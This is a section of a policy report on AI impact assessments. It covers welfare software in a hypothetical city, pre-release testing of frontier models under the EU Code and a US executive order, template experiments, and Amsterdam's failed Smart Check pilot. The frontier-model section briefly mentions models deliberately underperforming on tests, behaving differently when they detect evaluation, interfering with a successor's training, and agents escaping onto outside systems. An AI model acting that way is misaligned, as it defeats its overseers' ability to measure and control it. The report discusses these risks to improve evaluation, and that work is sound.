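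*The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026) gives an example from software security. An AI assistant may summarise its scans of a company's computers perfectly but have missed some of the most important ones. More tests of the summaries would not reveal this, so someone has to compare the scans with a list of the computers. Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, draw on professional experience and invented product examples rather than a systematic study.

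The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that testing before release can't anticipate every failure, so part of the budget should go to monitoring after launch. For treatments that are expensive to withdraw, Fenwick and colleagues discuss paying only for patients in a study until the results arrive. The city could similarly use the software in one district first and keep the staff who know the lottery, so that a mistake would be easy to undo.

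Expected loss is a poor basis for deciding how much to assess catastrophic risks. A one in 10,000 chance of losing €10 billion has an expected loss of €1 million, the same as an even chance of losing €2 million, so the formula assigns 461 hours of assessment to both. As with multiplied risk ratings, treating the two alike makes sense only for an organisation that could absorb either loss, and hardly any could pay €10 billion. The probability of such a large loss would also be a guess, because there is little evidence to distinguish one chance in 10,000 from one in 1,000.

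The formula can also let small losses to many people outweigh a severe harm to a few. If the chatbot with five million users is expected to waste 20 cents' worth of each user's time, the total loss is €1,000,000, which justifies 461 hours of assessment. If the program that sets home care for 200 disabled people has a one in ten chance of putting someone in hospital, and the treatment would cost €80,000, the expected loss is €8,000. The formula would justify no assessment for that program.

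An assessor should put a much higher price on an injury than the hospital bill, but the result then depends on that price, and a hurried organisation can set it low. It is safer to require a minimum amount of work on every severe harm and use the formula only for hours above that minimum. This minimum is in line with the UN rule that a low probability alone can't justify a low priority.

### The precautionary reply

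People who distrust this arithmetic often appeal to the precautionary principle. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the standard account of it in EU law. Under the principle, authorities may act when a scientific evaluation has identified a possible danger but can't determine the risk with enough certainty.

Even a dangerous system may not need endless assessment. The European Commission wants the scientific evaluation to be "as complete as possible", but it also requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, to take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and to change with new evidence. The protection of health takes precedence over economic considerations. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but in other cases it would be excessive.

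Precaution can shorten an assessment. If the city decides to keep paying every family during a check, it no longer needs to prove that stopped payments cause debt. The 50 hours of phone calls would then be worthwhile only for what else they might reveal. The value-of-information calculation gives the same result, because research into a harm can't change a decision the city has already made.

The principle has more effect on who has to do the work. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, but an authority taking precautionary action may, case by case, require the producer to show that it is safe. For AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, a lack of evidence would then count against release. Under the formula, by contrast, a harm without evidence tends to get a low probability and few hours of assessment.

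*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a critic named McGinnis, who thinks that AI regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits and should wait until regulators know more. It contrasts this with the view of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Where catastrophe is possible, Sunstein doesn't require that a measure's benefits exceed its costs, only that regulators choose the least expensive way to achieve their aim.

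McGinnis is right to worry about delay, since people may die if a medical system arrives a year late. But the need for better knowledge is a poor reason to oppose assessments, because they are one of the main ways to get it. Sunstein's position fits assessments better. It also resembles the legal condition of necessity, under which a regulator who needs a certain level of confidence has to choose the least burdensome test that provides it. Mougan and colleagues likewise think precaution is a strong reason to continue testing until confidence is adequate.

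### Small organisations

The same assessment is a greater burden for a small organisation. For a start-up with three employees, 461 hours is about 9% of the staff's working time for a year, while for a large bank the share is negligible. Mougan and colleagues accept that a regulator should consider a provider's capacity. However, the harm to the family whose payment stops does not depend on the provider's size.

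A reasonable compromise is to make the work cheaper for small organisations without accepting weaker conclusions. Customers could share the legal research, and a public body could publish test files for everyone. The start-up can also limit how many people its system affects at first. If it sells to one city instead of fifty, the expected loss is roughly a fiftieth as large, and the formula requires about 390 fewer hours, or none at all if the loss was already modest. The start-up can do the remaining work as it grows, provided it finishes each stage before adding customers. The minimum for severe harms would apply from the first customer.

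### A rule for stopping

Palia and colleagues advise evaluators to start with the decision to be made and then work out what evidence it requires. One confirmed failure may justify a repair, even if nobody knows how often it happens. Choosing between two products requires comparable tests of both, and launching a system requires evidence about the setting where people will use it.

Hagiwara and colleagues offer a simple rule for decisions that depend on a limit. The regulator calculates a range for the risk, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the whole range is below the limit, no action is needed, and if the whole range is above it, the regulator acts. The regulator needs more data only if the range includes the limit.

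The city could apply this to its own limit, under which the software may delay no more than 12% of single parents' correct applications. Suppose an assessor runs 50 old files through the software and it wrongly flags nine. The rate is 18%, but the range is about 11% to 29%, which includes the limit, so the assessor tests 150 more. If the total is 38 out of 200, the range is about 15% to 24%, which is entirely above the limit. The assessor can stop testing files, because the city already knows it has to change the software or reject it.

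This rule ignores the cost of the extra data, which the economic approach takes into account. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* describes a clinical trial in which researchers repeat the calculation at each interim analysis and continue only if they expect the next stage to be worth more than it costs. An assessor can do something similar with rough figures. Before each new task, they write down which decision it could change and find the least burdensome way to get the answer. They continue as long as the harm they expect the task to prevent outweighs its cost, including any losses from delay.

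Before the assessor stops, someone must have looked for every severe harm, however few people it would affect, using at least one method that could have revealed it. If the risk could still be above the limit after the city has done every check it can afford, the city must not treat the system as safe. It can limit how the system is used, run a small, reversible trial, or refuse the system.

Who decides to stop the assessment also matters. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with people who test generative AI. One said several leaders had hinted that the team's way of testing was unsustainable. Where outside authorities had set minimum thresholds, organisations tended to test only up to them. Palia and colleagues recommend that an independent reviewer challenge the evidence and that the record name whoever accepted the remaining uncertainty. In the city's case, the person who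 accepts it should be an official who would also have to answer to the families if the assessment had stopped too soon.

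## How are frontier models assessed before release, and in how much time?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Before releasing one, its developer tests it for a few severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, and publishes some of the results. Outside testers have had anything from a few days to several months. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, which may still be too short to find dangers that nobody has thought of. Some harms can also begin long before release, while the company is testing the model or using it internally. (The worked figures in this section are again invented.)

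### Starting from the danger

The city could assess its welfare software in about 200 hours because it knew what the software was for. But customers use a general-purpose model for many tasks, such as drafting contracts, tutoring children and searching programs for security flaws. Spending 200 hours on each of 1,000 uses would take the developer 200,000 hours, more than a year's work for 100 people, and customers would invent new uses soon after release.

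Developers therefore start from severe harms and ask whether the model could help to cause them, whatever its customers use it for. An assessment of cyberattacks might go like this:

1. The company writes a risk scenario. For example, a gang with moderate technical skill uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records.
2. Testers give the model the tools that such a gang would have and measure how far it gets into a practice network. They use a version without safeguards, because they want to know what the model can do, not how often it refuses.
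3. Other testers try to get the same help from the version that customers will use.
4. Evaluators from outside the company repeat some of the tests or design their own.
5. Managers compare the results with limits they set earlier and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.
6. The company publishes a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities, weaknesses, tests and safeguards.

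A capability test can easily underestimate a model. If the model breaks into the practice network in 30% of attempts, a test with a single attempt will probably end in failure, but an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of getting in at least once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers handle this problem. The methods it lists include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and measuring results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

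Safeguard tests can also give false reassurance. Suppose ten skilled testers each spend a week trying to bypass the filters and all fail. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of equally skilled people could still succeed in a week, and attackers can take much longer after release.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale harms, which it calls "systemic risks". The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may use other appropriate methods, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

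The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed the text would apply to between five and 15 companies. But the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

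Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, companies run light tests, often automated, throughout a model's life. They choose and justify the trigger points for these tests, such as a certain amount of training, a new group of users or access to a new tool. Before putting the model on the EU market, they carry out a full assessment, in which they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again. They repeat the full assessment when they have reason to doubt its conclusion, and generally every six months for their most capable models, but they can reuse any parts that are still valid.

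The full assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. For each one, Measure 3.2 requires tests that are at least state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find abilities they didn't expect.

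Appendix 3 requires testers to draw out at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the risk scenario could, and to test it with the tools that customers are likely to connect to it. They must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify release, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. Testers also need enough computing power, relevant expertise and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

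Evaluation teams also need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Appendix 3.4 gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. Because the figure is an example and not a fixed minimum, a company could defend a shorter period for a routine test, while a new kind of test might need longer. The example also seems to apply to each risk separately, so one small team that covered all four risks in 20 business days would probably fall short of it.

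### When lighter testing is enough

A company can do without outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that serves as a safe reference. The earlier model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and the company must have no other grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model has to meet three conditions:

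- the company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen;
- the model scores no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that add no material risk;
- no known difference between the two models would make the risk materially greater.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. If a cheaper version of an existing model scored lower on everything except hacking, the company would need outside evaluators only for that risk. This is a sensible way to save work and follows the proportionality test described earlier, because a second full evaluation would reveal little. However, it works only if the quick tests are hard enough to tell the two models apart.

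The Code also excuses a company that can't find qualified evaluators, but only if it looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### What the regulator and the public see

The company reports its assessment to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to check the assessment before release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object to this reliance on companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to verify test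 results itself.

Companies must disclose more to the regulator than to the public. The report to the AI Office must describe the access and resources that evaluators had, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The published summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and companies may omit it if it isn't necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. Many publish long system cards anyway. A card is most useful when it gives the dates of outside testing and the version tested, because finding no problems in three days is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none in thirty.

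As an impact assessment, a system card is detailed about what a model can do but contains little about the people it affects. The city can learn from the card how often the model makes things up, but it still has to find out for itself how many single parents will wait for their money, who can complain, and whether a clearer form would work better than AI.

### How much time testers have had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had been discovered only two months into testing. Former employees also criticised the company for testing earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through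 automation, and that the earlier and final versions were practically identical.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, but METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, made a similar complaint that month. It wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort would have brought out higher performance. A short test therefore tends to make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

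In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for a period of government testing. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, after the White House had postponed an earlier ceremony over worries about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Taft.

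The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers give the government access for "up to 30 days", so a single day would also fit the wording. The period ends when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be some time before the public gets it. Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, almost the same as the Code's 20. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was very good at manipulation but poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to qualify.

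Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported within days of the order that OpenAI would take part. But developers may have less choice than the order's terms suggest. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

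Outsiders can't easily judge whether 30 days is enough for the government's tests, because they don't know what the tests involve. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the framework in August but hadn't published it. It was still secret when Conner wrote in mid-October.

### Assessment has to start before the tests

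In 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) affected computer systems outside the companies testing them. A model can therefore harm people outside those companies before anyone decides to release it. According to Uuk, the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how such incidents changed their risk assessments.

Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the final version could not have caught these problems, which arose much earlier in development. It gives three reasons why such tests come too late or miss too much. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, for instance if the model interferes with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether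 its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

The Code only partly covers this early period. Companies may continue to develop or use a model, including internally, only if they have found the risks acceptable. But the only fixed deadline for a first full assessment is the day the model goes on the market. Before that, a company may rely on lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen. A company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers might never face the deadline.

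A better schedule would include a short assessment before each step that gives the model more access. Before agents first run with an internet connection, someone should find out which outside computers the agents could reach, who is watching them at night, how to stop them, and whom to warn if they get out. This might take a few days. Before hundreds of employees use the model, the company should test it for sabotage and hacking ability. The full assessment before release can then build on those results and would have fewer surprises.

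In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes making some of this law. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI, by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, considers this "speed limit" the most novel idea in the essay.

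Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable models. That is ten working days, half the Code's benchmark of 20, so an outside team that got the model on the first day would be only halfway through its tests when the wait ended. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time to finish the tests and act on the results.

| Source of the period | Length | What happens at the end | Status |
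|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests in early 2025 | Days, for some testers | Public release | Press report |
| EU Code of Practice (Future of Life Institute) | At least 20 business days, as an example | The company decides whether the risk is acceptable | Voluntary code |
| Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register) | Up to 30 days | Release to other trusted partners | Voluntary |
| Earlier version of that order (Taft) | 90 days | Release | Dropped |
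| Anthropic's own wait (Amodei) | 14 days | Use in research on more capable models | Experiment |
| Proposed US law (Amodei) | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | A much stronger model helps to build the next | Proposal |

### Speed or longer access?

Developers have a serious case against lengthy testing before release, because a model that can help a criminal find a flaw in a hospital's software can also help the hospital find it first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order also aims to give rural hospitals and community banks access to advanced models where appropriate, and each month of testing would delay that access.

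Competition also discourages long testing. A company that tests for three months while its rivals test for three days loses customers, and the public ends up using the less tested models. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he also wants the leading companies to slow down.

Evaluators argue that some dangers take time to find. For example, a team with a 10% chance each week of discovering a hidden ability would have a 34% chance of finding it in four weeks and a 61% chance in nine. Adding people can partly make up for having less time. Four teams working independently for four weeks would have an 81% chance, as long as they didn't all use the same method. But a study of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work takes as long as the laboratory work does, however many evaluators the company hires.

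Developing new tests also takes time. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Tests that were hard for last year's models may be too easy for this year's, and evaluators can't finish new ones until they know roughly what the new model can do.

A longer test doesn't have to mean fewer releases. If a company finishes a new model every three months and tests each one for a month, its engineers can train the next model during the test. Customers still get a new model every three months, though each arrives a month later. The company can shorten that delay by giving evaluators access to the model during training. They would then already know the model when the final version was ready, and could spend the last weeks checking what had changed.

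In September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*).

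Embedded evaluators can talk to staff and see how the company makes decisions, which a four-week test of a finished model would not show them. They may also become too close to the people they are checking. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A firm with that much at stake may find it hard to publish a damning report. Apollo also has an interest, because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

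On balance, the argument for speed justifies not imposing the same long wait on every model, but it is a weak reason to bring in outsiders only at the end, since earlier access would delay the company little. Where a long wait is necessary, a law that binds all competitors would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of waiting, at least within one country. Congress may not pass such a law soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

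How a model is released should also affect how long it is tested. A company that runs a model on its own servers can start with a few vetted customers, keep testing, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If it lets anyone download the model, it can't take the copies back, and users can remove the safeguards. A downloadable model therefore justifies much more testing before release than an equally capable one that stays on the company's servers.

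### The social effects that drop out

Only the four specified risks are compulsory in every full assessment under the Code. When companies look for other systemic risks, they must also consider a longer list that includes effects on mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democracy. But they have to analyse such an effect fully only if they conclude that it is a systemic risk, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination in hiring may not qualify because older and weaker models discriminate too, so a company could drop it from the assessment even if its new model screened ten times as many applicants.

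A deployer's assessment covers some of these effects. A city that used a frontier model to score welfare applications would still have to do its own fundamental rights impact assessment. But people who use a chatbot in their private lives are not deployers under the AI Act. If a teenager talks to one for four hours every night, no school or city has to assess the effect, and the developer may have tested the model only for the four compulsory risks.

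Effects that build up across companies are also easy to miss. Suppose five models together eliminate 10,000 translators' jobs, and each developer estimates that its own model accounts for 2,000. Each developer might consider that too small to be a systemic risk, and holding back one model would save few jobs if translation agencies could switch to the other four. A public body that could collect usage figures from all five would be better placed to study the combined effect.

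Companies could do more of this work under the existing Code, which lists surveys, interviews with ordinary people and community consultations among the ways to gather information about a risk, but lets companies choose the method. A developer with 50 million users could survey a random sample of 2,000 about sleep, loneliness and work before a major release and again six months later. The results could not prove that the model caused a change, but they could identify changes to investigate. The first round could run alongside the security tests without delaying the launch.

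## Do assessments find harms and change systems?

Filling in an assessment can make people think of harms they would have missed, and a few assessments have helped to change or stop a system. Nobody has shown how much harm assessments prevent. The experiments mostly measure what people write or say within about an hour of using a template, and evidence about real systems comes from individual cases. The best documented case is Amsterdam's attempt to build fair software for checking welfare applications, which went through several assessments and then failed in a live trial.

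### Experiments with templates

The largest experiment tested how well people can use an assessment that someone else wrote. Bogucka and colleagues gave 235 people in the United States two documents each, a short card about one AI system and a full report about another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. After reading each document, participants wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

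| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.2 | 3.5 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.3 | 3.6 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.9 | 2.9 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Every group scored at least a full point higher with the card. But emails scored higher for covering several topics, such as risks, benefits and safeguards, and a short card makes it easy to go through these in order. There was no correct verdict on either system, so the scores don't measure whether readers of the card made better decisions. Some participants found the card too simple, and its designers advise against replacing the full report with it.

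Finding the harms is harder, especially for people who see no need to look. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed one technology organisation for about 22 hours. Its governance team provided templates, training and coaching, but the data scientists largely ignored the templates. One team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

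The same researchers then asked 29 practitioners to look for harms in their own projects, using parts of Microsoft's assessment template. Everyone began without help, and six left the harms section blank. For the second task, each participant received two stories, written by a language model, about how their system might hurt someone. The researchers randomly gave some people plain stories and others stories designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. One of the latter describes maintenance software that learns that few people use a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repair until a disabled employee gets trapped inside.

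People who read the surprising stories spent 16.6 minutes on the second task, up from 5.4 on the first, and listed an average of 2.3 harms, up from 1.3. Among people who read plain stories, the time hardly changed (from 7.5 minutes to 8.3) and the average number of harms fell slightly, from 1.5 to 1.3. Random assignment makes this fairly good evidence that people find more harms when an assessment gives them a reason to care. But a longer list may contain more unlikely harms, and one participant called a story "very implausible". The evidence on lasting effects is weak, because only nine of the 25 people contacted two months later replied. The six who had read surprising stories described changes such as stricter data checks, but people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply.

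*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) studied the effect of completing a whole template. In an 80-minute online class, 38 students worked in small teams, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and user representatives. Each team used a Canadian, American or Microsoft template to assess an invented video chatbot, which was general-purpose for half the teams and interviewed job applicants for the other half.

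Afterwards, half the students chose a different value than before, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent one for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Of the 19 students who changed this rating, 15 became more concerned. A split this uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 50 if the students had answered independently, but they had just talked in teams.

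The students also named effects that nobody in the class had listed before, including lost jobs. What they noticed depended partly on the template. All five students who added stereotyping to their main concerns had used the Microsoft template, which asks about it. Several who used the American template, the only one with a question about under-18s, added effects on children. This supports the argument for a broad list of topics.

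The class had no group that discussed the chatbot without a template, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the change. Some students didn't understand how Canada's form turned their answers into points. One noticed that many of its mitigation questions were only about whether a procedure existed, so a poor procedure would count as much as a good one. Students with the general-purpose chatbot found that parts of all three forms didn't fit it.

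The weakest evidence comes from asking professionals what they think of a template. For *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed one with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. Eight practitioners and five experts then compared a report on a meeting assistant, completed using the new template, with a more conventional version. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, and both as easy to use. The eight practitioners are described in the text as new participants, but in the published tables they have the same ages, jobs and specialisms as eight of the people who helped with the design. If they were the same people, they were judging their own work. In any case, nobody checked whether the report revealed a harm that the developers had missed.

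Officials in the Australian pilot reported changes to real projects in 41% of surveys, but the pilot had no comparison group. Following one project from start to finish helps show what assessments contribute when a system is used with real people.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began to design Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation, much as the invented city's software did. Until then, caseworkers had made that choice. More than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, but those applicants might still have had to hand over bank records, receive an unannounced home visit or wait for their money.

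The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) quotes a forecast that the software would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The article is a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

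Dutch officials had good reason to be careful after the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it reached its results, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

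*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the software in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment, an AI impact assessment, a quick security scan and the IAMA, the human rights assessment that Dutch organisations complete in group sessions. The city also consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

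The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. After three meetings, the city had reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. In March 2022, the council still asked the city to abandon the experiment. It wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

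In May 2022, analysts ran the software on about a year of past applications, and specialists re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The software wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people. Amsterdam also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing such software. The caseworkers' mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more.

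How unfair the software looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
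| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The software treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more often a mistake. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model that makes errors generally can't equalise all four figures. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice was reasonable but political, and the city council knew nothing of the project until March 2023, the month the live pilot was due to begin.

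To correct the bias, the developers gave less weight in the training data to faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. The gap in the city's chosen measure almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction made things worse for full-time parents, whom the software already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not checked how the software treated applicants with children.

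In mid-2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected software. (The register dates the pilot to April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August.) This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The software caused more investigations instead of fewer and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The software now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

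An assessor could have warned the city about part of this failure before the pilot by comparing the training data with caseworkers' decisions. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Software that learns from such data tends to flag too many people. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the software flagged an application.

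The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the software wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, the figure would be about 3%. (These counts are invented.)

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Its manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the software. Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot did well on the chosen measures and ended because of the council's concerns. The journalists' version is better supported, because it matches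 Groot Wassink's explanation and rests on figures the city itself calculated.

According to the Pulitzer Center, the city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. These amounts cover the whole project, including developing the software, and the city gave no separate figure for the assessments. If the software had saved €2.4 million a year as planned, the savings would have covered the spending in about three months. More than four years passed from the start of the design to the decision to stop, two of them after the city first consulted the Participation Council.

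Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of the bias tests and the pilot, which compared the software's flags with what investigators found, rather than because of the written assessments. The preparation still helped, since the city had decided what to measure and tried the software on a limited number of people first. But the unfairness continued after the software was stopped, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that problem.

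### How accurate are the predictions?

Amsterdam's assessors expected fewer investigations, but there were more. The software was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, but this advantage disappeared in the pilot. One project isn't enough to establish how often such forecasts are wrong, and nobody has compared a large number of AI impact assessments with later results. Researchers have checked some forecasts from environmental assessments, which have been around longer.

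A 1987 study by the political scientist Paul Culhane compared 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements with what happened. Few were plainly wrong, but fewer than 30% were clearly close to the outcome. Many were so vague that almost any result would have fitted them. Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements covered only testable numerical forecasts. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% would be a perfect match. Accuracy averaged 33% when the damage was worse than expected and 53% when it wasn't.

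These audits are old and concern things like dust, noise and water, so the percentages don't apply to software, but vague predictions are a problem for AI assessments too. No result could disprove "The system may affect some groups more than others." If the invented city instead predicts that its software will delay at most 12% of single parents' correct applications in the first six months, anyone with the records can check. AI assessors can check predictions more easily because software can log every decision, while a river takes years to monitor.

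However, organisations have to reassess systems after deploying them. A review by the City of Rotterdam found that staff were carrying out human rights assessments of algorithms, but not entirely to the original requirements, and that re-evaluation of algorithms already in use was still insufficient.

### The case against self-assessment

Critics of impact assessments say the main problem is that the organisation that wants the system also assesses it, and they doubt that better forms would solve this. The law professor Andrew Selbst argued in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that companies will interpret a duty to assess their systems in ways that suit their existing routines and interests. Selbst still supported assessments, partly because their records could help regulators learn how companies make decisions.

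*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Kozlowska, 2021) summarises an objection by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues to the way organisations define impacts. An impact is usually something measurable that stands in for a harm. A company might promise that its face recognition will work almost equally well for all groups, with a difference of no more than 10%. That figure doesn't measure the harm to a person whom machines repeatedly fail to recognise. Metcalf and colleagues add that an assessment changes little unless some outside body can demand changes.

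Amsterdam's fairness measure illustrates the first objection. It counted wrong flags but not the home visits or late payments that followed. If the software had wrongly flagged 5% of every group one year and 10% of every group the next, it would have been perfectly fair by this measure in both years, despite doing twice as much harm in the second. A partial remedy is to judge fairness and usefulness together. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a voluntary Dutch profiling guideline that does this. Thirty-five organisations spent more than a year preparing the guideline, and it is too new for anyone to know whether it works.

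Critics also say that assessments seldom lead an organisation to drop a system. This may be true, but public records can't show whether it is. Canadian departments, for example, publish the version of the questionnaire they complete shortly before launch, so a project dropped at the design stage may leave no public record. The study of Canada's visa software mentioned earlier also examined a system that went into use. Counting only published assessments would therefore understate how often assessments stop projects.

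### Do the remedies work?

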